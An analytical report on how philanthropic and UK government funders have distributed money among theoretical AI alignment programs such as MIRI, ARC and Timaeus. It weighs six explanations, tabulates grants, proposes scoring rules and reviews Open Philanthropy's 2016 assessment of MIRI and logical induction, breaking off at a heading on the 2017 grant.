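# Why funders back some theoretical AI alignment programs and not others: weighing the explanations

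## What theoretical alignment research is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) researches the problem and funds others to work on it. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into stopping systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Most people in the field now run experiments on existing models, while a smaller group works mainly with mathematics and conceptual analysis. Philanthropists and governments pay for most of this theoretical work, and they have distributed their money very unevenly.

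Nearly all the systems that worry these researchers come from deep learning. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and choose a loss function that scores how wrong its outputs are. An algorithm then repeatedly nudges the numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

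### What makes a program theoretical

A theoretical alignment program is a sustained line of research that tries to make AI systems safe mainly through mathematics or conceptual analysis, not experiments on models. The most purely theoretical kind is agent foundations, which studies how idealised agents reason, decide and hold goals, without assuming that they are neural networks.

In *Agent foundations* (2025), the researcher Alex Altair describes days of reading maths books, pacing and trying to prove theorems. He writes that he has never felt the need to run an experiment, because the agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and building one to study would be far too dangerous. In his view, today's models do not display the phenomenon he studies, so the field lacks understanding of facts it already has. Alan Turing, similarly, could work out the theory of computation in 1936 without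 waiting for laboratory results.

In a long reply to Altair's post, a critic notes that humans are available for study and current models are cheap to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic asks, why expect it to hold for the first dangerous systems, and why should anyone in AI safety pay for it? Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Turing machines and information theory. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists later checked them against experiments.

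Much research falls between these positions. AISI's list of the fields from which it wanted proposals, which My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces for applicants, runs from most theoretical to most empirical, with information theory and cryptography first, learning theory near the middle, and interpretability and benchmark design further down. The word "mainly" in the definition therefore matters. Two of the programs below routinely probe trained networks, but they still count because the claims they test come from a mathematical theory developed for other purposes. They differ from agent foundations in their closeness to deep learning, meaning how far a program's central claims can be stated about, and tested on, trained neural networks.

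### The programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, did more than anyone to create agent foundations. Its researchers asked how an agent should decide when it is part of the world it reasons about, how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and how to build a system that lets its operators correct it. MIRI's leaders have since moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

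Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its theorists look for a formal way to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. They use what they call heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. They hope such an explanation could reveal when a network is producing a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

Timaeus launched in 2023 with a research agenda based on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Applied to neural networks, the theory relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, of the University of Melbourne, established the agenda. The group looks for phase transitions, moments in training when a network's internal structure changes abruptly, and calls this approach developmental interpretability.

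Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a theory of agents using the mathematics of what a learner can guarantee from limited data. One part of it, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions, so that an agent can have guarantees in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Her group is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

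John Wentworth, an independent researcher, works on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds learning about the same world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. If that is right, human concepts should have counterparts inside an AI system that researchers could look for.

Simplex, founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, starts from computational mechanics, which has roots in physics and describes what an optimal predictor has to keep track of. The theory predicts particular geometric shapes in a trained network's internal activity, and the group looks for them.

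PIBBSS supports work on several theories. Its name stands for Principles for Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and it aims to bring knowledge to alignment research from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature (Ammann, 2022, *PIBBSS*). It runs a research fellowship and is now called Principles of Intelligence.

### The funders and how they decide

A grantmaker investigates and recommends grants, which a donor pays for. The funders below differ mostly in who their grantmakers are and how many of them must agree on a grant.

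Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Salaried program staff decide which grants to recommend. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of them, lists three routes to a grant. Staff review proposals, often sent in response to a published request. They renew past grants and look especially for ways to expand the best-performing ones. They also design organisations they think should exist, then headhunt founders for them.

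Even the first route involves less choosing among proposals than an outsider might expect. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that he spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals. When he wrote, three investigators were handling a technical safety budget that had grown from $40 million to over $140 million in a year. According to *New roles on my team*, an account of an earlier hiring round, all three people then working full-time on the technical safety team left during 2021. Open Philanthropy's opinion of a piece of mathematics may therefore be the opinion of one or two people in a particular year.

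The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses temporary panels of recommenders to advise funders, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on which grants to make. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* describes the method, which Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed. The recommenders read the applications and give each applicant a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. Tallinn specifies similar functions for how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates where the money would go under many ways of delegating decisions among the recommenders, who argue and revise their numbers. Tallinn has the final say.

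Twelve recommenders in three tracks took part in 2025, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An applicant's total is the sum of what the recommenders in each track want to give and what a simulated average recommender would give. A minority of the panel can therefore secure a large total for an applicant that the rest would barely fund. For example, the six Main Track recommenders recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, while the three Freedom Track recommenders recommended about $1 million. Nearly all of PIBBSS's total was a pledge to match other people's donations.

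The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early grants, many of them to individuals. Its parent, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The LTFF's managers worked part-time and spent most of their week on the kind of work they funded. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) defends using part-time managers, arguing that full-time grantmakers rarely have the deep understanding needed to back overlooked or low-status ideas.

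The Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) deliberated fairly informally. Its managers wrote out an explicit estimate of costs and benefits for 5 to 20% of grants, according to a guess in one answer under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). Any one manager could veto a recommendation, according to the rules a manager described in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. LTFF is now closing, and a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff is taking over its niche.

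Some people have worked with both SFF and LTFF. Habryka co-developed SFF's method, served on LTFF, and has started Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses SFF's method and will distribute much of LTFF's remaining money. When SFF and LTFF fund the same program, their grants are therefore not always independent judgements of it.

A grant through Manifund, a funding platform, needs the fewest people to agree. Donors give a budget to a regrantor, an individual who grants it at their own discretion, and Manifund publishes the size of each grant and the regrantor's reasons for it. According to Manifund (2025), the regrantors for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, each with at least $100,000 to give, typically in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A program can get started if one regrantor believes in it, but it probably won't get large that way, since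 the platform's running tally, Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, shows 331 grants totaling $5.1 million.

The two British bodies both spend public money but choose what to fund in opposite ways. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives a program director a budget and wide freedom to design a research program and pick the teams. One such director, David Dalrymple, conceived ARIA's main program in this area, Safeguarded AI, which funds work towards mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

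AISI's Alignment Project looks more like an ordinary science competition. AISI received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101, judging them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60 winners. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applications have closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

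### The puzzle and six explanations

With this many doors to knock on, one might expect the theoretical programs to end up with roughly comparable support. They have not. A few have drawn substantial money, while others have lived on small grants or closed. At least six explanations are available:

1. Funders back theory that stays close to deep learning, because somebody can test its claims on a trained network.
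2. Funders already hold a portfolio of interpretability grants, and they pay for the theory that fits into it.
3. Funders back founders with a strong track record (past results, reputation, personal standing) and would have backed the same people on another topic.
4. Money goes to programs that can offer milestones, meaning results promised by a date that an outsider can check.
5. A program gets money when the grantmaker reading the proposal has the technical background to judge it.
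6. Timing decides a good deal, since programs that sought money during the 2022 funding surge met richer donors than those that sought it after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

These explanations are hard to weigh mainly because several can be true at once. Timaeus studies trained networks and also describes its work as a kind of interpretability, so the first and second explanations both predict that it would get a grant. The informative evidence comes from funding decisions for which two explanations predict different outcomes. Examples would be decisions about whether to fund a famous theorist whose work doesn't address neural networks, or an unknown group whose theory makes precise predictions about language models.

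### Four outcomes that an explanation might account for

"Getting funded" runs together four things, and an explanation that does well on one may be useless on another.

The first is whether a program gets funded at all. The evidence is lopsided because funders publish their grants but seldom their refusals. A missing grant may not be a refusal. In a reply to comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker lists reasons a group that the staff rate highly can still be short of money: the group wants a wider mix of donors, the extra spending falls below the staff's bar, the staff funded it too recently to look again, or it is waiting in their queue.

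The size of a grant depends heavily on the funder, so comparing sizes makes most sense within a single funder. A regrantor with $100,000 cannot give as much as a Coefficient Giving program officer can, however good the mathematics is. A grant can also be much larger than the applicant's first request. Mendel recalls that a researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing and, after several conversations about more ambitious plans, ended up with a $1 million grant shared with a collaborator.

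Performance should matter more in renewals than in first grants, because by then the funder has some results to look at. If milestones matter at any stage, they should matter at this one. But this again varies by funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changes its recommenders every round and warns applicants that past funding does not guarantee another recommendation. A program may therefore lose SFF's support only because different recommenders reviewed it.

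The explanation based on grantmakers' backgrounds is clearest in its prediction of which funder will pay. A program should get money from funders where someone can understand its mathematics, and lose that money when the person leaves. Timing is much less useful for predicting which funder pays, except that a donor must have money at the time. Any explanation that assumes all funders judge alike has trouble accounting for a theorist whom Coefficient Giving passes over and SFF supports.

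## Recording which programs were funded

Testing the six explanations first requires a list of who paid for what. The entries should be funding decisions, not programs, because a funder can change its mind about a program. Open Philanthropy made four decisions about general support for MIRI between 2016 and 2020, and the last grant was fifteen times the size of the first. A list showing only MIRI's total of about $14.6 million would hide this increase.

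The record of each funding decision needs the date, funder, recipient, amount and the funder's stated purpose. The amounts can be hard to determine, even when funders publish them.

### Settling the amounts

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Its second grant was $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). Its third was $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019), but that published figure was updated to include money added in November 2019 to the original February award. MIRI (2020) put the second half of the grant at about $1.06 million. If the two halves were equal, the original award was about $2.1 million and the addition about half a million.

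Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant to MIRI at $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750. The figures differ because, as MIRI explained, the other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had begun to give through Open Philanthropy. A record of funding decisions should use the larger figure, because one committee decided the whole amount.

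ARC's record is shorter. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records another $1.25 million over two years. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy still listed only those two grants to ARC. Earlier in 2022 ARC had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm. After FTX collapsed, ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and by 2024 it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). This report still counts the award because the FTX Foundation chose to fund ARC, and the explanations are supposed to account for such choices.

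Manifund (2026) reports a first $143,000 for Timaeus from its regrantors in August 2023 and $455,000 from SFF later that year. The $455,000 actually came through two processes, SFF's own round and Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside it. Lightspeed had its own recommenders, but Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. SFF (2023) published the results together, listing $426,000 for Timaeus through SFF and $29,400 through Lightspeed. SFF knew the Lightspeed amounts before settling its own, so these shouldn't count as two independent decisions to fund Timaeus.

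The footnotes to that announcement show that Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, received $275,000 plus $438,000, or $713,000, so it got more of Tallinn's money in the same round than Timaeus did. Without the footnotes, the total appears to be $493,000. The figures differ because SFF had already made Orthogonal a speculation grant, an advance paid before the round finishes, which replaced part of the $493,000.

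In January 2025 Timaeus received two grants from Open Philanthropy totalling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Manifund lists one grant of $1.5 million and another of $2 million for that year. The $1.5 million grant is probably the two January grants combined. Manifund is the only source for the $2 million grant, and the table marks it that way.

In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Resolution names seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from AISI. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund assigns Timaeus a fifth of the full $160 million and calculates a 53-fold return for the donors of 2023. Without the conditional money,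 the same method gives about 36-fold. Any figure for how much of the grant counts as support for singular learning theory would be a guess, so Resolution has its own row.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also reports an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Good Ventures lists an earlier award of $1.65 million over three years to the group of Scott Aaronson, an established theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, for work on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require.

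The British totals are upper limits on what theory received. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI. AISI's Alignment Project began with over £15 million and had reached £27 million when AISI announced the winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Resolution, some of whose founders helped run the project, puts it at £30 million. Individual awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI. Some went to plainly theoretical work. Ben Van Roy's project aims at a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Another winner, the non-profit LawZero, is building an AI system that it hopes will be safe by design, work that is mostly not theory.

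| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | General support |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years, after an increase in November | General support, including workshops and internships |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years, including Delo's share | General support |
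| Early rounds | LTFF | John Wentworth | $30,000 | Individual research |
| Early rounds | LTFF | Alex Turner | $30,000 | Individual research |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 | General support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | ARC | $1,250,000, later returned | Not published |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | Timaeus | About $143,000 | Six-month project on developmental interpretability |
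| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | Timaeus | $455,400 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | Orthogonal | $713,000 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed | ALTER, which has housed Kosoy's work | $339,900 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | PIBBSS | $186,000 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed | "Shai Interpretability Research", possibly Simplex's Adam Shai | $75,500 | Not published |
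| 2024 | ARIA | Safeguarded AI, all teams | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
| By 2025 | Open Philanthropy | University of Texas at Austin (Aaronson) | $1,650,000 over three years | AI safety and computational complexity |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $1,557,000 in two grants | Operating expenses |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | About $2 million, on Manifund's account only | Not published |
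| 2025 | SFF | PIBBSS | About $1 million, nearly all a matching pledge | Not published |
| From July 2025 | UK AISI and partners | 60 projects | £27 million | Alignment research in many fields |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million conditional | Rigorous alignment research |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million initially | Institute drawing mathematicians into AI safety |

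Turner was a doctoral student when the LTFF funded him. His grant and Wentworth's are included to show how little money many theorists have worked with.

MIRI's funding fits the first explanation poorly. Until 2026, MIRI had the largest total from Open Philanthropy of any alignment theory program in the table, although its main research had nothing to do with neural networks. Timaeus got about $4.2 million from all the listed funders before the merger, even counting the award that only Manifund reports. Either closeness to deep learning mattered less before about 2020, or something else outweighed it in MIRI's case.

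### A yearly total for comparison

The relative size of Timaeus's $1.5 million in January 2025 grants depends on which figure for the funder's 2024 giving is used. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects that year, and the grants would be 13% of that. They would be under 1% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2024, but that figure also covers security and fieldbuilding (work that brings people into the field).

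The narrower figure is closer to the amount theorists compete for, but it covers only one year and is an outlet's estimate of spending by its own main funder. The broader figure is better for tracking growth. It rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be roughly a sixfold increase in two years. Resolution's base grant is about 70 times what Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus in January 2025, so budget growth explains only a small part of the difference.

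### Rules for scoring the programs

Four of the explanations concern the program itself, and a scorer can rate a program from 0 to 2 on each. Track record has three rows because a program's ratings for results, reputation and personal standing often differ.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to deep learning | Central claims concern idealised agents, logic or computation in general | The program argues that its claims apply to trained networks but has not tested them on one | Central claims concern trained networks, and the program has tested some of them |
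| Interpretability fit | No attempt to explain networks from their internal workings | Concepts or tools that interpretability researchers could use | The program produces such explanations itself |
| Track record: past results | Nothing public | Published results | Results that outside researchers have used or publicly praised |
| Track record: reputation | Unknown in AI safety | Known to specialists | Known across the field |
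| Track record: personal standing | No research post outside the program | A junior research post | A senior post, such as a professorship |
| Milestones | No result that an outsider could check | A checkable result without a date, or a dated plan without a checkable result | A checkable result with a date |

The other two explanations concern the decision, so the record should include the grant's investigator and the grant's date. For instance, Nick Beckstead was the main investigator for MIRI's 2016 grant, whereas a committee set the amounts in 2019 and 2020.

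Two people should score every program separately, ideally without knowing how much money it got. They then check how much more often they agree than they would by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If the scorers agree on 15 of 20 programs and would agree on 8 by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.58, which is passable. A much lower value would mean that the scoring rules are too vague to use, and the scorers should rewrite them before looking at any grants.

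Scorers may use only information that was public before the grant. This rules out the funder's own explanation, which is usually the most informative document about a grant but appears afterwards. A scorer who reads there that the reviewers were unimpressed will mark the program's results down, and the score will then be based partly on the decision it is supposed to predict. Scorers may still use facts on the same page that were already public, such as a list of published papers.

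### Two programs scored

MIRI in 2016 and Timaeus in January 2025 make a useful contrast. The scores below are illustrative, since two people haven't scored the programs independently.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. None was about neural networks, so MIRI scores 0 on both closeness to deep learning and interpretability fit. MIRI had announced a second agenda based on machine learning in May 2016, but very little work on it existed when Open Philanthropy investigated. That agenda doesn't affect the scores because the rule is to score what a program has done.

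MIRI scores 1 for past results, having published papers, including one at a conference on computer-assisted proof. Its best-known result, on a method called logical induction, was still unpublished during the review, so it can count towards the 2017 score but not the 2016 one. MIRI scores 2 for reputation, having written at length about the alignment problem since 2001, and 0 for personal standing, since it worked outside mainstream academia. It scores 0 for milestones because it had not promised any research result by a set date. Its written predictions about how the reviewers would react to its papers don't count as milestones, since they concerned the review rather than the research.

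Timaeus scores 2 on closeness because it was already testing singular learning theory on trained networks, and 2 on interpretability fit because it calls its approach a form of interpretability. It scores 1 on past results because it had published papers but had launched only fifteen months earlier. Its reputation also scores 1, but personal standing scores 2 because Murfet is a university mathematician. Two scorers would probably disagree on milestones. One who looks only at the grant's stated purpose, operating expenses, would find nothing to check and give 0, while one who also counts the plans Timaeus had published for earlier donors might give 1.

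The three track record scores should stay separate because averaging them hides differences between programs. MIRI and Timaeus have similar averages, 1 and 1.3, even though MIRI was famous within AI safety and had little academic standing, while Timaeus was less well known but had a professor behind it.

The pair also can't separate the first two explanations, because closeness and interpretability fit vary together. Aaronson's complexity theory could help separate track record from interpretability fit, since he clearly scores 2 on personal standing and the work probably scores 0 on interpretability fit.

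### What the public record leaves out

The biggest gap in the record is rejected proposals. UK AISI is more open than most funders, and its published counts imply a success rate of about 7%. But it did not name the applicants it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether agent foundations proposals succeeded less often than interpretability ones. Coefficient Giving does not list its rejections either, and it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

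A record that lists only funded programs can easily suggest a preference that funders don't have. Suppose 50 programs close to deep learning and 10 far from it apply for money, and funders approve a fifth of each group. The public record will show ten grants for programs close to deep learning and two for the others. A reader could conclude that funders strongly prefer theory about neural networks, even though they approved both groups at the same rate.

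MIRI's 2016 grant is useful to the record partly because Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had considered giving a larger amount, $1.5 million a year for two years, and decided against it because of doubts about the research. The record should have a column for amounts that funders considered or applicants requested, even though most of it will be blank.

Some theorists never apply, perhaps because they have university posts, expect a refusal, or do not want to write proposals. Murfet gave up tenure to work on singular learning theory for alignment, according to Resolution. While he had tenure, his university presumably paid for part of the program's theory, and that money does not appear in any list of grants. Funders also influence who applies, since some of the biggest requests began when a grantmaker encouraged the applicant.

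General support grants create a different problem, because they can pay for anything the organisation does. In 2022 ARC had, alongside its theorists, a team testing whether language models could do dangerous things on their own, which later became the separate organisation METR. ARC's November 2022 grant does not specify a split between testing and theory, so counting the full $1.25 million as theory probably overstates what the theorists got. Grants to ALTER raise the same problem, because it does policy work as well as hosting Kosoy's research.

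Searching by organisation name can also overcount or undercount a program's funding. A search of SFF's 2023 awards for MIRI finds $341,000 that MIRI received only on behalf of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development. A search for Timaeus alone misses the rest of its program. The same list has $20,000 for the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory and $50,900 for a project labelled "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". Neither grant went to Timaeus, but a total for the theory should probably include both.

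## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's mathematics

Most entries in the table come with a sentence or two of explanation, but Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, for $500,000 in 2016, comes with a long account of the reasoning, published reviews and a published reply from MIRI. Open Philanthropy wrote so much because its staff found MIRI's work hard to assess and expected other donors to want a frank opinion of it.

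### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would show what one more hire might contribute. This also made the review less likely to include older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on. Christiano, who had not yet founded ARC, was one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt (then at Stanford), Christopher Olah (then at Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI).

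Two advisors read each of four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all outside reviewers, judged how new and difficult the results in the same papers were. Only the advisors judged whether such work would reduce the risk from AI. A fifth result, on logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

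The advisors generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

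One paper that did impress people concerned software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that version trustworthy. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency. MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and her co-author Ramana Kumar built a tool that lets a system verify a slightly weaker copy of itself, which can verify a still weaker one, down to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimates that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather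 than by proving theorems. The other advisor considered it about as promising as most safety proposals.

The other two papers with published reviews were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave one that learns from statistical patterns. An outside reviewer found gaps in the second paper's main proof, and MIRI posted clarifications. An advisor objected that "Inductive Coherence" guarantees only what a system will do eventually, when the useful question is whether a particular system is behaving reasonably now.

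MIRI had expected unenthusiastic reviews. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) reproduces the forecasts he sent as MIRI's executive director before the reviews came in.

| Paper | Soares's chance that an outside reviewer would call it "good" | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, on self-verifying systems | 10% | Outside reviewer impressed, advisors doubtful about relevance |
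| Kosoy, on optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Unimpressed |

Each paper received one or two outside reviews, so these forecasts imply about one "good" verdict in total. The actual result was close to that, although the clearest praise went to a paper that Soares had given only a 10% chance.

The forecasts also make the reviews harder to use as evidence. MIRI held that reviewers without time for a long exchange would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that is true, a bad review does little to distinguish a failing program from a successful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in comments written before the reviews, saying he expected useful safety ideas to have such simple cores that most reviewers would think they could have thought of them too. But no short outside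 review could count against a program that accepts this view, and a funder needs some way to find out if the program is wrong. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem and saw no compelling alternative.

Soares agreed with many of the criticisms of individual papers and traced the remaining disagreement mainly to two questions. He thought that aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder than the advisors expected. He also thought that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. An advisor who expects the first advanced AI to use deep learning regardless of such research will see little use in even a good theory of ideal reasoning.

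Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the alignment problem better. It might also be because people who find a subject unpromising tend to stop thinking about it, or because he had collaborated with MIRI. But his optimism had limits. One of the anonymous advisors cited an essay by Christiano to support the view that the obstacle in the Fallenstein and Kumar paper probably wasn't serious.

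### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Despite its doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 rather than nothing, partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it even if it was better than it looked.

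Open Philanthropy's other reasons for supporting MIRI had less to do with the mathematics. Its advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem deserved some support. MIRI had helped other researchers and organisations get started, shared Open Philanthropy's values, and could use the money immediately. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should get something for it. Finally, MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might turn out better.

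Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which was close to what it expected to give strong academic groups.

Open Philanthropy's rejection of the larger grant is what we would expect if funders favor work close to deep learning. Apart from the advisors' consensus, the staff had their own intuition that safety research works best when closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning, and they counted MIRI's lack of hands-on experience against it. Reviewers admired the technical quality of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper but doubted its relevance, and its quality was not enough to secure the larger grant.

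But if closeness were the only factor, MIRI would have received no grant. Track record, in the form of reputation, explains why it got one. Interpretability and milestones don't explain the grant, since MIRI offered neither. The judges' technical background is harder to separate from closeness, because three of the four advisors came from machine learning and might have undervalued unfamiliar mathematics. As for timing, the grant came long before the 2022 surge, and a shortage of money was not among the reasons for limiting it.

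### Logical induction

The unpublished fifth result turned out to matter most. In its response to the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but pointed out that the two criticised papers on probability had led directly to logical induction. Logical induction both respects logical relations and learns statistical patterns, although the simplest methods for doing each had conflicted.

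The problem comes from a rule of probability theory: if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a consequence of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The rule then requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this example to show that probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about facts that one could work out but hasn't.

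Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 50 cents on day n, the reasoner gives the statement a 50% probability that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. A slow deductive process keeps proving theorems while traders look for mispriced shares.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit this market. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that the time needed to choose the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the result, defines exploitation by the value of the trader's holdings. Each day, the holdings have a possible value for every assignment of true and false that is consistent with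 the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed floor. The criterion therefore allows traders to make some money, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk.

For example, suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", however large n gets. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells a share for each digit collects 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, making 20 cents a share. The trader can limit its losses while its profits keep growing if it stakes only part of its money and waits for old bets to settle. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

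Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many other desirable properties follow. For instance, its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. They also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. An advisor had made much the same complaint about "Inductive Coherence".

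### The grant of 2017

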